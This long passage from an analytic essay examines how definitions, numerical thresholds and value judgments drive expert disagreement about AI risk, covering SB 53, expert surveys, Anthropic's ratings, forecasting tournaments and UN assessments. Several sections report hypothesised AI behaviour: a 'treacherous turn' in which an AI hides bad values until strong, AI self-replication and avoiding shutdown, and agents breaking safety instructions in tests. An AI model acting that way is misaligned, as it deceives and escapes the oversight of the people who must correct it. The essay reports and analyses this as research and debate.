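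Differences of this size between definitions can look like disagreements about AI. The experts in the survey gave 18 of 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030 if nobody adds further safeguards, while forecasting tournaments had produced figures between 0.01% and 0.35% for the same date. But Saeri and colleagues point out that one of those tournaments counted only events that kill at least 800 million people, whereas their survey counted a million deaths, or a loss of $100 billion with no deaths. Some of the gap probably reflects real disagreement, since specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than experienced forecasters do, but nobody can measure how much until both groups answer the same question.

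### Lives, dollars and other harms

A definition with two thresholds also implies a rough exchange rate. In SB 53, $1 billion counts for as much as 50 people, or $20 million per person. In the survey, $100 billion counts for as much as a million deaths, or $100,000 per death. The drafters probably didn't intend either figure as a price. Saeri and colleagues also warn that their levels may not match across kinds of harm. They suggest, for instance, that permanent authoritarian rule might belong with 100 million deaths rather than one million.

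The rate still affects the results. If the financial threshold is easier to reach than the death toll, an expert may assign most of the "catastrophic" points to expensive events that kill few people, while an official who reads only the headline will probably imagine mass death.

The survey's threshold for financial catastrophe was originally $10 billion. After pilot tests, Saeri and colleagues raised it to $100 billion, partly because some of the risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year. They also wanted to follow earlier work on global catastrophes, which tends to start at $100 billion or more. The estimates of current damage are evidence, but they didn't force the change. The team could have kept the threshold and concluded that a catastrophe was already under way. It apparently took "catastrophic" to mean something worse than the losses that society already tolerates,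 which is a judgment about tolerance. (The change also left a hole in the scale, because a loss of $50 billion is now too large for "severe" and too small for "catastrophic".)

### Words that describe and judge

"Catastrophic", "severe" and "safe" are what philosophers call "thick" terms. In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), Bernard Williams used the word for concepts such as treachery, brutality and courage. The facts determine whether a thick concept applies, but applying it also normally gives people a reason to do something or avoid it. "Good" and "wrong", by contrast, evaluate without describing much. Someone who calls the grid attack catastrophic describes a large loss and usually also implies that somebody should have prevented it.

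Some philosophers, including R. M. Hare, thought that every thick term splits into a description and an evaluation. "Catastrophic" might then mean "kills more than 50 people", plus the judgment that this is terrible. Assessors could then report on the description and leave the evaluation to parliament.

Hilary Putnam argued in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy* (2002) that facts and values can't be separated in words such as "cruel". The word can't simply mean "causing great suffering", because surgeons caused great suffering before anaesthetics and were not normally cruel. Putnam thought that people can't work out which cases the word covers unless they understand the evaluation behind it.

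"Catastrophic" passes a similar test. Suppose an AI system forges so much evidence that a country can't hold a credible election for ten years, though nobody dies and no property is damaged. Many people would call that a catastrophe. It has almost nothing physical in common with a pandemic or a ruined power grid, so they must be grouping these events by how bad they are. Putnam therefore seems right about the everyday word, but legislators can stipulate a meaning in a statute. A judge can apply a threshold of more than 50 deaths even if she thinks 50 deaths are too few to be called catastrophic. Legislators still make a value judgment when they choose the number or consider whether to add ruined elections to the list.

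"Safe" is harder to define. William Lowrance proposed in *Of Acceptable Risk* (1976) that a thing is safe if people judge its risks acceptable. By that definition, two engineers can agree on every probability and still disagree about whether a model is safe. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework allows the company to deploy a model when the remaining risk "falls within acceptable levels", but the section on accepting risk gives no probability for those levels.

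### Mixed claims

The philosopher Anna Alexandrova has studied the same problem in research on well-being. In *Can the Science of Well-Being Be Objective?* (2018), she uses the term *mixed claim* for an empirical claim in which the definition of at least one variable presupposes a value judgment. For example, researchers can test whether unemployment lowers well-being only after someone decides what it means for a life to go well. Alexandrova thinks scientists should keep making such claims, but she advises them to state the value presuppositions openly, check whether people who disagree about values could still accept the finding, and consult the people the research concerns.

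Saeri and colleagues' finding that 18 of 24 AI risks have at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes is a mixed claim. They follow much of this advice by publishing their thresholds, calling the 10% line a reference level for comparison, and warning that small changes to the scale could move some risks across it. They also label some of their experts' disagreements, describing disputes about who is vulnerable to a risk as mostly empirical and disputes about who is responsible for dealing with it as mostly about values.

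MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the public summary of the survey, goes further and states that most established frameworks for managing risk would treat a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years as "intolerable". The paper makes a similar claim about "many" frameworks and cites guidelines from two US agencies that manage dams. But the level of risk a government accepts for a burst dam doesn't settle how much risk it should accept of a $100 billion loss spread over the world economy. Using the word "catastrophic" for both applies a judgment about the first to the second.

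The survey's data would allow Alexandrova's second check, because the experts spread their points over five levels of harm. A table could show the chance of harm at or above each level, so a government that considers $1 billion catastrophic would no longer have to rely on a threshold a hundred times higher.

### What a number fixes

A numerical threshold does make "catastrophic" checkable. If a company and a regulator disagree about whether the grid attack counts under SB 53, they can count the deaths and value the equipment. Without the threshold, they could agree on both figures and still disagree about whether the attack was catastrophic.

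No experiment could show that 50 deaths is the right threshold for catastrophic risk. An earlier version of SB 53 set it at 100, according to an analysis by the California Assembly. New York also started at 100, for what it then called "critical harm", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). SB 53 requires officials to review some of its definitions every year, such as the computing power that makes a model "frontier", in light of new technology and research. The definition of catastrophic risk isn't one of them. This seems sensible, because engineers can tell legislators when a computing threshold is out of date but have no special knowledge of how many deaths are too many.

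The choice of what to leave out matters at least as much. If human hackers had closely directed the model during the grid attack, the same 40 deaths and $2 billion would probably fall outside SB 53, because the model would not have acted without oversight or escaped anyone's control. The law also leaves out harm that builds up one victim at a time. The UN panel mentions documented deaths linked to chatbots that reinforce users' beliefs, but even 500 such deaths wouldn't count if each was a separate incident. SB 53 also excludes lawful federal government activity, though that may reflect the limits of a state's power more than its values.

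Saeri and colleagues used a broader list of ten areas of harm, including privacy and democratic norms, but it omits harm to animals and to AI systems. They told experts to judge risks to AI welfare by adapting the column for human rights. The experts found this difficult, and Saeri and colleagues warn readers not to take the low ratings as a sign that the risk is unimportant.

The numbers also cover only the size of the harm. A risk under SB 53 must be "foreseeable and material", but the definition sets no minimum probability. A developer could accept the figure of 50 deaths and still decide that a 1% chance of that many deaths isn't material.

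### "Very low" and "low"

Anthropic's ratings express probability only in words. Its July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 bases the assessment on a comparison with an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, which the company judged to pose "very low alignment risk". Anthropic found that Opus 5 was no more capable overall and showed no new worrying traits. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, quotes a longer version of the rating, "very low, but higher than for models released before Mythos Preview". In September 2026, Anthropic rated the risk for Claude Opus 5.5 as "low".

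The risk had already risen without a change of label. Anthropic rated Opus 4.8 in nearly the same words as Opus 5. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 also called the risk "very low", though higher than for previous Sonnet models. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, thezvi argues that the true risk keeps rising because capabilities improve faster than the methods for controlling them.

The labels could mislead readers about how much the risk has changed. Suppose "very low" covers any chance of disaster up to 10 in 10,000, and three successive models have chances of 3, 9 and 11 in 10,000. The label changes only between the second and third models, although the risk rose three times as much between the first and second.

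The move from "very low" to "low" could reflect new evidence, for example if Opus 5.5 was more capable or behaved worse in tests. It could also reflect a change of definition, if Anthropic moved the threshold between the two ratings or considered a broader range of harms. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a commentary on the company's August 2026 risk report, that report covers only the most catastrophic outcomes of misalignment. A model could therefore pose a "very low" risk in that sense and still often misbehave in small ways.

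Better evidence could change a rating even if the model's behaviour didn't. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* finds the model's "very low" rating more reassuring than the tests can justify, though it doesn't claim that Opus 4.8 is unsafe. The post questions whether the tests measure what they should, and notes that the model may recognise when it is being tested and that similar AI models judge the results. A company that accepted this criticism might raise its rating.

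The ratings can't show whether Anthropic's tolerance for risk has increased. It released both models, so it evidently found "low" acceptable in September, but its tolerance has increased only if it would have held back a "low" model in July. The company could settle the question of definition fairly easily by rating Opus 5 again by September's standard. If the older model also came out as "low", the standard or the evidence about that model would have changed. To show whether its tolerance had changed too, the company would have to publish the highest probability of disaster at which it would still release a model, before it had a model to release.

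## Finding where opposing experts part

Anthropic can explain its own ratings because it knows what evidence and threshold it used, but when several experts reach opposite verdicts, somebody has to find out where their reasoning diverges. Researchers have tried to do this by getting opponents to argue at length, breaking a dispute into the steps of a model, and using language models to compare people's public statements.

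### Eight weeks of argument

In a forecasting tournament in 2022, AI specialists thought human extinction from AI much more likely than superforecasters did, and neither group persuaded the other. Some readers suspected that the superforecasters hadn't understood the arguments. The Forecasting Research Institute followed up with an *adversarial collaboration*, in which people who disagree work together to find out what evidence would change their minds. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe it in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024).

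The project ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023. It had 11 "concerned" participants, who were AI safety researchers and other researchers familiar with AI, and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. They argued on an online forum and in about 35 moderated video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31, including time spent reading and forecasting as well as in discussion.

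Everyone forecast the same event, an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100. This meant either human extinction or a collapse that, for at least a million years, keeps the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year.

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |

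The discussions did little to produce even this small convergence. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said this was because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap either. In a closing survey, each side could state the other's best arguments much as the other side did. The sceptics argued that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out by 2100, and that killing everyone is hard. Some of the concerned group argued instead that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive.

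### Scoring a crux

A *crux* is a question whose answer would change a person's conclusion. Participants and staff came up with about 250 candidates, nearly all about events before 2030. For 33 of them, participants quickly estimated how likely the event was and how high the risk of catastrophe would be if it happened. Rosenberg and colleagues then calculated the risk if the event didn't happen.

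In one of their examples, Alice puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%. She sees a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown, and in that case she would raise her estimate to 28%. Her two possible future estimates have to average out to 20%, so if it doesn't happen she must lower her estimate to

(20% − 0.35 × 28%) / 0.65 = 15.7%.

The *value of information* of a crux is how much a person can expect to learn from its answer. If *p* is Alice's present estimate and *q* her estimate after an answer, that answer counts for

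*q* × log(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) × log((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)).

This is zero if her estimate doesn't move, and it grows as the estimate moves further. Averaging it over the two answers, weighted by their probabilities, gives a score of 0.0045 (with base-10 logarithms). If Alice learned for certain whether the catastrophe will happen, the score would be 0.217, so this crux scores about 2% of the maximum. For at least half the participants in each group, their own best crux scored roughly 5 to 10%.

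A second score measures how much closer the answer to a question would bring two people's forecasts. Suppose Alice puts the risk at 1% and Bob at 40%, but both would say 90% if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030 and less than 1% if it didn't. Then they disagree only about growth, and by 2030 they would nearly agree about the risk. None of the real cruxes would narrow a gap nearly this much. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI systems can replicate on their own and avoid shutdown. Its answer should narrow the gap between the median pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, about 5%.

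The table gives median answers for five of the questions. Each median is calculated separately, so the figures in a row needn't be consistent with each other.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance | Risk if yes | Risk if no | Sceptics: chance | Risk if yes | Risk if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers find AI can replicate and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% | 22.8% | 1% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Respected AI safety researchers change their minds | 20% | 6% | 32.4% | 3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
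| Superforecasters change their minds | 30% | 28% | 16.7% | 5% | 1% | 0.02% |
| Major powers go to war | 11.5% | 40% | 18.9% | 2% | 0.2% | 0.12% |
| US growth averages more than 4% a year | 25% | 25% | 25% | 10% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

If the testers did make such a finding, the sceptics' median would rise tenfold but still be 24 points below the other group's. Most of the questions that were most informative for one group were not very informative for the other, so a government that paid to answer them might change only one side's views. For each group, one highly informative question was whether people it trusted would change their minds. That is of little use to a minister, because someone would still have to find out what would persuade those people.

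The cruxes explain so little partly because of arithmetic. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ever raising it to 1%, because that chance alone would imply a present risk above 0.1%. Also, 70 of the years up to 2100 come after 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues add that participants may have pictured different events. If told that an AI had "resisted shutdown", a worried forecaster might imagine it defying a government, while a sceptic might imagine something that only technically met the definition. In that case, the forecasts still contained some conceptual disagreement.

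These answers were also given three years before the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. The sceptics generally said that real demonstrations of dangerous capabilities would change their views more than theory would, so some may give different figures today.

### The next thousand years

The groups agreed much more about the distant future. For the next thousand years, the concerned group's median probability of at least one very bad outcome from AI was 40%, and the sceptics' was 30%. The outcomes were extinction, a halving of the population, and human well-being below 4 on a 10-point scale.

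This question covered a longer period and more kinds of harm than the main one. Another question helps to separate the effects of these two differences. Asked how likely AI was to kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, the concerned group said 32% and the sceptics 1%. The gap was as wide as on the main question, though the harm was less extreme. This suggests that the longer period accounts for most of the agreement, although the other question didn't cover low well-being.

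The sceptics also saw a 90% chance, and the concerned group an 88% chance, that by 2100 AI would outperform people in over 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work. But the concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. Much of their dispute is therefore an extrapolation disagreement about timing. An official who read only "20% and 0.12%" would probably conclude that the sceptics consider AI safe, but several sceptics said they didn't.

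Rosenberg and colleagues trace some of the remaining gap to broader outlooks. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinction of many large animals after humans arrived. The concerned group also put more trust in multi-step theoretical arguments. A dispute about how far to trust such arguments is partly empirical, since somebody could check how often they have turned out right, but it doesn't fit neatly into any of the four kinds.

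### Mapping one dispute

An argument map breaks a dispute into steps, so readers can see which step the two sides disagree about. *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence* (Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy, 2017) maps a dispute between the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. Superintelligence here means AI far more capable than people across a wide range of fields.

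Their model, ASI-PATH, is a fault tree, a diagram that risk analysts use to show how separate failures combine into a disaster. A catastrophe requires six things:

1. Superintelligence is possible.
2. Somebody builds an AI that improves itself.
3. People fail to contain it.
4. People fail to give it safe goals.
5. It doesn't develop safe goals by itself.
6. Nothing deters it from acting on its goals.

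The probability of catastrophe is the product of the six probabilities. Bostrom and Goertzel's dispute doesn't concern the first, second or sixth, so Baum and colleagues set these to 1, which leaves *P*₃ × *P*₄ × *P*₅.

The dispute over containment is about whether people would notice an AI's bad values in time to contain it. Bostrom describes a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well while it is weak, because it knows people would otherwise shut it down, and strikes once it is strong enough. Goertzel thinks that keeping up the deception would be too hard for an AI less intelligent than people. He expects it to reveal its bad values before it learns to hide them, which Baum and colleagues call a "sordid stumble". If he is right, people can contain a dangerous AI early, and *P*₃ is lower.

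Bostrom argues that a simple goal, such as counting grains of sand, is easier to program into an AI than anything like human values. Goertzel replies that AI systems are getting better at learning complicated things, and human values may be just another of them. That would lower *P*₄. Baum and colleagues add that nearly every human has tolerable values but almost nobody could take over the world, so an AI may acquire good values more easily than the ability to take over. They admit that AI minds may not resemble ours in this respect.

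The last dispute is about whether a badly designed AI would improve its own values. Bostrom expects it to protect its current goals, because a future self with different goals would no longer pursue the current ones. Goertzel suggests that nearly all superintelligent minds may converge on a few values such as joy, growth and choice, which would lower *P*₅.

Invented numbers show how each dispute affects the result:

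| | Close to Bostrom's view | Close to Goertzel's view | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| *P*₃: containment fails | 0.8 | 0.4 | 2 |
| *P*₄: people fail to give it safe goals | 0.9 | 0.3 | 3 |
| *P*₅: it doesn't develop safe goals itself | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.8 |
| Catastrophe | 65% | 6% | 10.8 |

Because the probabilities multiply, so do the ratios (2 × 3 × 1.8 = 10.8). If research settled the dispute about *P*₄ in Goertzel's favour, the first estimate would fall from 65% to 22%. Settling the dispute about *P*₅ the same way would lower it only to 36%. An assessor who averaged the two estimates and reported 35% would lose the information about how much each dispute matters. Baum and colleagues, also using illustrative figures, found that the best degree of confinement for an AI depends on the balance between the first two disputes.

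A map can also leave out part of an argument. Goertzel grants that superintelligent minds might converge on values that people find abhorrent. If so, an AI that began with good values could drift towards bad ones. The tree has no path for this, because every catastrophe in it requires that people first fail to give the AI safe goals. Anyone who used the tree to quantify Goertzel's argument would therefore include only the reassuring part.

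All three are disagreements about extrapolation, since nobody has built a superintelligence. Testers can examine a present-day version of the first by checking whether current systems misbehave openly before they learn to hide it. But the evidence would be biased, because testers see only the deceptions that fail.

### Comparing 7,526 pairs of arguments

An adversarial collaboration takes months, and a map covers one dispute at a time. Koçak and colleagues instead used language models to analyze 491 episodes, from 2018 to March 2026, of the Lex Fridman Podcast, an interview series that often covers AI. Two models independently extracted each guest's conclusions about AI and the premises behind them, and a third compared the two extractions and made the final decision.

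The models sorted premises into five types, which roughly correspond to the four kinds of disagreement as follows. The examples come from interviews with the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, and the last example is implied.

| Premise type | Example | Kind of disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | Countermeasures have always followed technological breakthroughs | Empirical |
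| Forecast | Superintelligence will emerge gradually | Extrapolation |
| Causal | People can use good AI systems against rogue ones | Extrapolation, or empirical if an experiment on existing systems could settle it |
| Definitional | Controlling a superintelligence permanently amounts to building a perpetual safety machine | Conceptual |
| Evaluative | Human extinction is unacceptable | Value |

On existential risk, the models compared every optimistic argument with every pessimistic one by a different speaker, 9,182 pairs in all. They classified 7,526 pairs (82%) as incompatible, meaning that one person could not hold both conclusions. The models then looked for the premises at which each pair diverged and separated *root* divergences from derivative ones, which would disappear if the speakers resolved the root.

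Causal premises made up 40.1% of the roots, forecasts 25.7%, facts 19.0%, values 11.1% and definitions about 4%. The 7,526 pairs provide less evidence than the same number of independent pairs would, because they come from only 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions, each of which appears in many pairs. Koçak and colleagues allow for this in their margins of error.

The results also depend on the categories. Koçak and colleagues used four types in an earlier version of the study, none of them specifically for forecasts. If forecasts counted as claims of fact, facts would be the largest group, at 44.7%. Under the terminology used here, the shares also depend on how causal premises are classified. If all of them reach beyond present data, extrapolation accounts for 66% of the roots and empirical disagreement for 19%. If experiments on existing systems could settle all of them, the shares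 are 26% and 59%. The actual shares must lie between these figures, but the published totals don't show where.

The debates about jobs and about AI companionship look different:

| | Existential risk | Jobs | Companionship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist–pessimist pairs that contradict each other | 82% | 37% | 26% |
| Roots: causal | 40% | 38% | 42% |
| Roots: forecast | 26% | 48% | 11% |
| Roots: factual | 19% | 8% | 7% |
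| Roots: values and definitions together | 15% | 7% | 40% |

On jobs, the speakers mainly disagree about whether AI will create new work to replace the old, as earlier technologies did. The companionship debate is more about what counts as a good relationship. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the chatbot company Replika, argues that conversational AI can reduce loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman doesn't dispute her measurements, but he values contact with real people more and doubts that an AI can replace it. This debate is small, so its larger share of disagreements about values and definitions could be due to chance.

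The top row is perhaps the most useful for an official. In nearly two thirds of the pairs on jobs and three quarters of those on companionship, the optimist and the pessimist had made claims that one person could believe together. A report that counted the experts on each side would present all of these pairs as disagreements.

### LeCun against Yampolskiy

According to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, while LeCun puts it at practically zero. On the podcast, LeCun concluded that people can manage the risks through gradual development and countermeasures. Yampolskiy, who also helped make the Bostrom–Goertzel map, concluded that nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence, any more than they can build a perpetual motion machine.

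The language models found seven divergences, three of them roots:

- *Will AI improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up?* (Forecast.) LeCun expects systems as smart as a cat first, with engineers adding guardrails at each step. Yampolskiy expects systems that keep rewriting themselves.
- *Could good AI systems stop rogue ones?* (Causal.) LeCun thinks so, because many groups will build AI at the same time. Yampolskiy answers that an existential risk allows no second chance.
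- *Does the history of countermeasures apply?* (Factual.) LeCun points out that defences have followed every breakthrough, and Yampolskiy gives the same answer as before.

The other four follow from the first question. One is about analogies, since LeCun compares AI safety to jet engines, which engineers refined over decades until they were reliable.

Koçak and colleagues conclude that the two men disagree about how the technology will behave and not about values, since both consider extinction unacceptable. Their map makes a sprawling argument much easier to follow, but some of its labels are doubtful. The third root is marked as factual, yet both men could accept the whole historical record and still disagree about whether it is a guide to something unprecedented, which would be a disagreement about extrapolation. The second and third roots also rest on the same premise of Yampolskiy's,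 so they may not be independent.

"Manageable" and "impossible to guarantee" don't contradict each other. Nobody can guarantee that a jet engine will never fail, and people fly anyway. Yampolskiy's standard is software without a single bug for a hundred years or more, while LeCun seems to accept the standard that applies to aircraft. An interviewer could have asked both men whether they would accept a one in 10,000 chance of catastrophe per century. If LeCun said yes and Yampolskiy said no, they would have a value disagreement that the comparison missed, in addition to their enormous disagreement about the probability.

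### Tools, agents and economies

The 2025 survey of 111 AI experts also found that the beliefs behind their verdicts fall into two clusters. Respondents who see AI as a "controllable tool" tend to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch off an AI that misbehaves, and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. Those who see AI as an "uncontrollable agent" expect advanced systems to develop a drive for self-preservation. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), AI safety researchers rated the statement about switching AI off 1.3 on average, and academics rated it 2.9. Only about ten of the respondents were safety researchers, though, and most of them had taken part in the fellowship programme that funded the survey.

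*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* attributes some of the disagreement to how experts conceive of AI. That part is mostly a disagreement about extrapolation, although it sounds conceptual. If both sides stopped using the words "tool" and "agent", they would still disagree about whether an advanced system would resist being switched off.

The survey also hints at respondents' values. In it, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks. If the same people answered both questions, at least 20% agreed with both statements. These respondents may think the risk is smaller than people say but still too large to ignore.

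An elicitation of forecasts about AI's economic effects, which the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cited in 2026, found that forecasters disagreed mostly about what would happen within a given scenario, rather than about how likely each scenario was. Suppose two economists both expect 2% annual growth if AI progresses slowly. The first puts the chance of fast progress at 30% and expects 3% growth in that case, for an overall forecast of 2.3%. The second puts the chance at 50% and expects 8% growth, for an overall forecast of 5%. If the first economist adopted his 50% probability, her forecast would rise only to 2.5%. If she instead adopted his 8% growth estimate for fast progress, it would rise to 3.8%. Better forecasts of AI progress would therefore do little to narrow the gap between their growth forecasts.

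### Do values matter so little?

Koçak and colleagues found that values were not the largest source of disagreement in any of the three debates. They cite the Forecasting Research Institute's project as independent support, reasoning that months of argument gave participants ample opportunity to reveal any unstated values.

That support is weaker than it looks. The institute chose participants because they gave very different probabilities, then asked all of them about one precisely defined event. Two people who both said 1% could not have ended up on opposite sides, even if one would halt AI development and the other would continue it. The fixed definition also removed most of the room for conceptual disagreement. Because the project was set up to explain a gap between forecasts, it is unsurprising that it explained the gap mainly with other forecasts.

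Values still came up. Some sceptics wrote that they considered a 1% risk high, and one argued that governments should respond the same way to a 1% and a 25% chance of most of humanity dying, because both were "too damn high". The sceptics were also more likely than the concerned group to name caution about unlikely disasters among the best arguments for concern. These sceptics may be closer to their opponents about what to do than the forecasts of 20% and 0.12% suggest, while other people with the same low forecast might see no reason to act.

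The podcast has its own selection problem. Its guests are mostly scientists, engineers and entrepreneurs, and its host tends to ask about technology. A debate among trade unionists, patients or members of parliament might well be more about values.

Guests also left many of their values unstated. The language models had to infer 42.5% of the evaluative premises, compared with about 9% of the factual ones, by assuming that each speaker's argument was coherent. Koçak and colleagues rightly point out that this is better than ignoring unstated values. But the most natural premise to fill in is one that everybody shares, such as "extinction is bad". A premise like "a 1% chance of extinction is worth a cure for cancer" is much harder to infer if the speaker never says it. Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted arguments against summaries of what the guests had said, and accepted 196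 without reservation. That check can't show whether the models inferred the unstated values correctly.

Even the published share isn't negligible. If values make up 11.1% of the roots in the average pair, at least one pair in nine must have a value disagreement among its roots. Counting roots also doesn't measure how much each one matters. A single disagreement about acceptable risk can separate two people who agree on everything else, as it did for the retired regulator and her colleague.

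Both studies give good reason to think that differences over values don't explain the gap between a forecast of 20% and one of 0.12%. They provide much less evidence about how far experts disagree on acceptable risk, because neither measured it. The Forecasting Research Institute could have asked its 22 participants for the highest probability of catastrophe at which they would still let AI development continue.

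## The UN panel and the International AI Safety Report in 2026

The people who write official assessments could ask their contributors the same question. Policymakers would see the answers only if the writers had a way to publish disagreement, and the two international assessments of AI differ in how they do this.

### Who decides what goes in

The UN General Assembly appointed the 40 members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in February 2026. They first met in March and released their preliminary report on 1 July, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. The panel presents the report's content as a "broad consensus" and adds that no member "is expected to endorse every single point". It doesn't state how many members must agree before a sentence is included, or how a member can record an objection.

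In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke traces this gap to the panel's founding. He used to negotiate on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries. He writes that governments couldn't agree on detailed principles, so they passed a vague resolution that left the panel's leaders to write its rules of procedure. Developing countries had wanted governments to give the panel some guidance, but richer countries opposed any channel for political influence. In the IPCC, by contrast, member states decide the procedures, review drafts and approve the summaries, and an assessment takes six or seven years.

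A team of over 30 people, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, writes the *International AI Safety Report*. Outside specialists comment on early drafts. A later draft goes to the experts nominated by governments, a group of senior advisers, and reviewers from civil society and from companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. The team incorporates comments "where appropriate", and Bengio has "ultimate responsibility" for the report, although a disclaimer says it doesn't necessarily represent even his views. The team can therefore write that experts disagree without getting every side to approve the wording, but readers depend on a small group's judgment of which disputes to mention.

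The two assessments are not independent. Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel, and two of its other members, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers to the safety report. The panel cites that report repeatedly, for instance on the dilemma of whether to act early or wait for evidence. An official who finds the same conclusion in both therefore does not have two separate confirmations of it.

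### Three disputed subjects

Bengio and colleagues come close to labelling the kind of disagreement experts have about loss of control. They trace it to differing views of "future AI capabilities, behavioural propensities, and deployment trajectories". Most of that is extrapolation, though testers can examine the propensities of existing systems. They are less careful elsewhere, writing that some experts consider loss-of-control scenarios implausible, while others consider them "sufficiently likely that they merit attention" because the harm could be so severe. A probability of 1% could fit both descriptions. The two groups might therefore agree on how likely the scenarios are and, like the retired regulator and her colleague, differ only about how much risk is acceptable.

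The UN panel writes that as people give AI systems more agency, "the risk of losing control of one or more AI agents grows significantly". It adds that current oversight can't adequately manage this risk. The passage doesn't mention any disagreement, although five months earlier the panel's co-chair had put his name to a report saying that some experts consider the most extreme outcomes implausible.

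Bengio and colleagues again explain the source of disagreement, this time about jobs. They attribute it "in part" to economists' different assumptions about whether AI will eventually do nearly all tasks more cheaply than people, and whether new kinds of work will appear. The UN panel also explains the disagreement well, but only in a footnote, where it attributes most of the differences between the economic forecasts described earlier to "how labour markets absorb AI, not whether AI advances". That sentence should have been in the main text, because a labour minister could use it to decide what to study.

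The panel is less convincing when it compares countries. It reports that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI fell by roughly 15% relative to others, while Danish data show almost no effect. It takes this as evidence that the same technology has different effects under different institutions. But Bengio and colleagues cite research that found no effect on overall employment in either country, and other studies that found declines among young workers. The contrast may come partly from comparing young Americans with Danish workers in general. Researchers could check this by comparing the same age groups in both countries, so the panel is presenting an open empirical question as settled.

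The assessments differ most on future capabilities. Bengio and colleagues present four scenarios for 2030 from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), ranging from a stall in progress to an acceleration. Each has a historical precedent. Passenger aircraft, for example, stopped getting faster after about 1960, while DNA sequencing improved at an increasing rate for two decades. Bengio and colleagues report "little expert consensus" on which scenario is most likely, with disputes over questions such as whether energy and good training data will run short. In a pilot study they cite, specialists in forecasting AI gave a median 20% chance that six years' worth of progress would soon happen in two, while superforecasters gave 8%.

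The UN panel describes only one sequence under the heading of "possible" trajectories, in which early agents are followed by networks of agents and more capable robots, and in the long term by "self-organizing and self-improving agents" with exponential acceleration. It mentions shortages of energy and data as obstacles but describes no future in which they stop progress.

| Subject | Bengio and colleagues name | They don't name | UN panel names | It doesn't name |
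|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Extrapolation, partly empirical | Definitions, acceptable risk | No disagreement | All four kinds |
| Jobs | Extrapolation | Values, such as growth against job security | Extrapolation | Doubts about the US–Danish comparison |
| Future capabilities | Extrapolation | What counts as matching humans | No disagreement | Whether progress will continue at all |

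A labelled version of the panel's passage on loss of control could read:

In laboratory tests, AI agents have broken safety instructions to avoid a shutdown. Researchers disagree about how well such tests predict what agents do in ordinary use (empirical disagreement), which more incident records could help resolve. Some use "loss of control" only where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible, while others include brief lapses (conceptual disagreement). Researchers also disagree about whether later systems will be able and inclined to evade oversight (extrapolation disagreement). Of our 40 members, [number] would restrict such agents now even if the chance of a catastrophe were only 1%, and [number] would not (value disagreement).

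The panel would have to poll its members to get the missing information. The poll might take an afternoon, and members may not want their governments to see the result.

### A smoothed consensus

A week after the preliminary report came out, researchers at Umeå University in Sweden criticised the panel for leaving out its members' disagreements. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, call the result a "smoothed broad consensus". They expect 40 experts from different disciplines and regions to disagree, and think the panel's value lies in making those disagreements visible. They want the panel to publish how it reaches conclusions, what counts as consensus and how it treats minority positions. They also want it to present the competing views, and the basis for each, wherever members disagree, which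 is close to a labelled report. They do not oppose the project, and Virginia Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel.

The criticism is mostly fair, but the panel does report some disputes among outside researchers, such as the economists' differing forecasts. It reports none among its own members, the people a government might want to question.

Tucker and colleagues also ask why the panel emphasizes the most advanced AI and catastrophic risk over the everyday harms of existing systems, and note that this matches the research interests of some prominent members. The complaint about emphasis seems overstated, since two of the panel's seven chapters of findings cover human rights, democracy, culture and child safety, and the panel discusses at length how badly AI serves most of the world's languages. But the panel says only that it focuses on "some of the most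 pressing" opportunities and risks, so readers can't check how it chose them.

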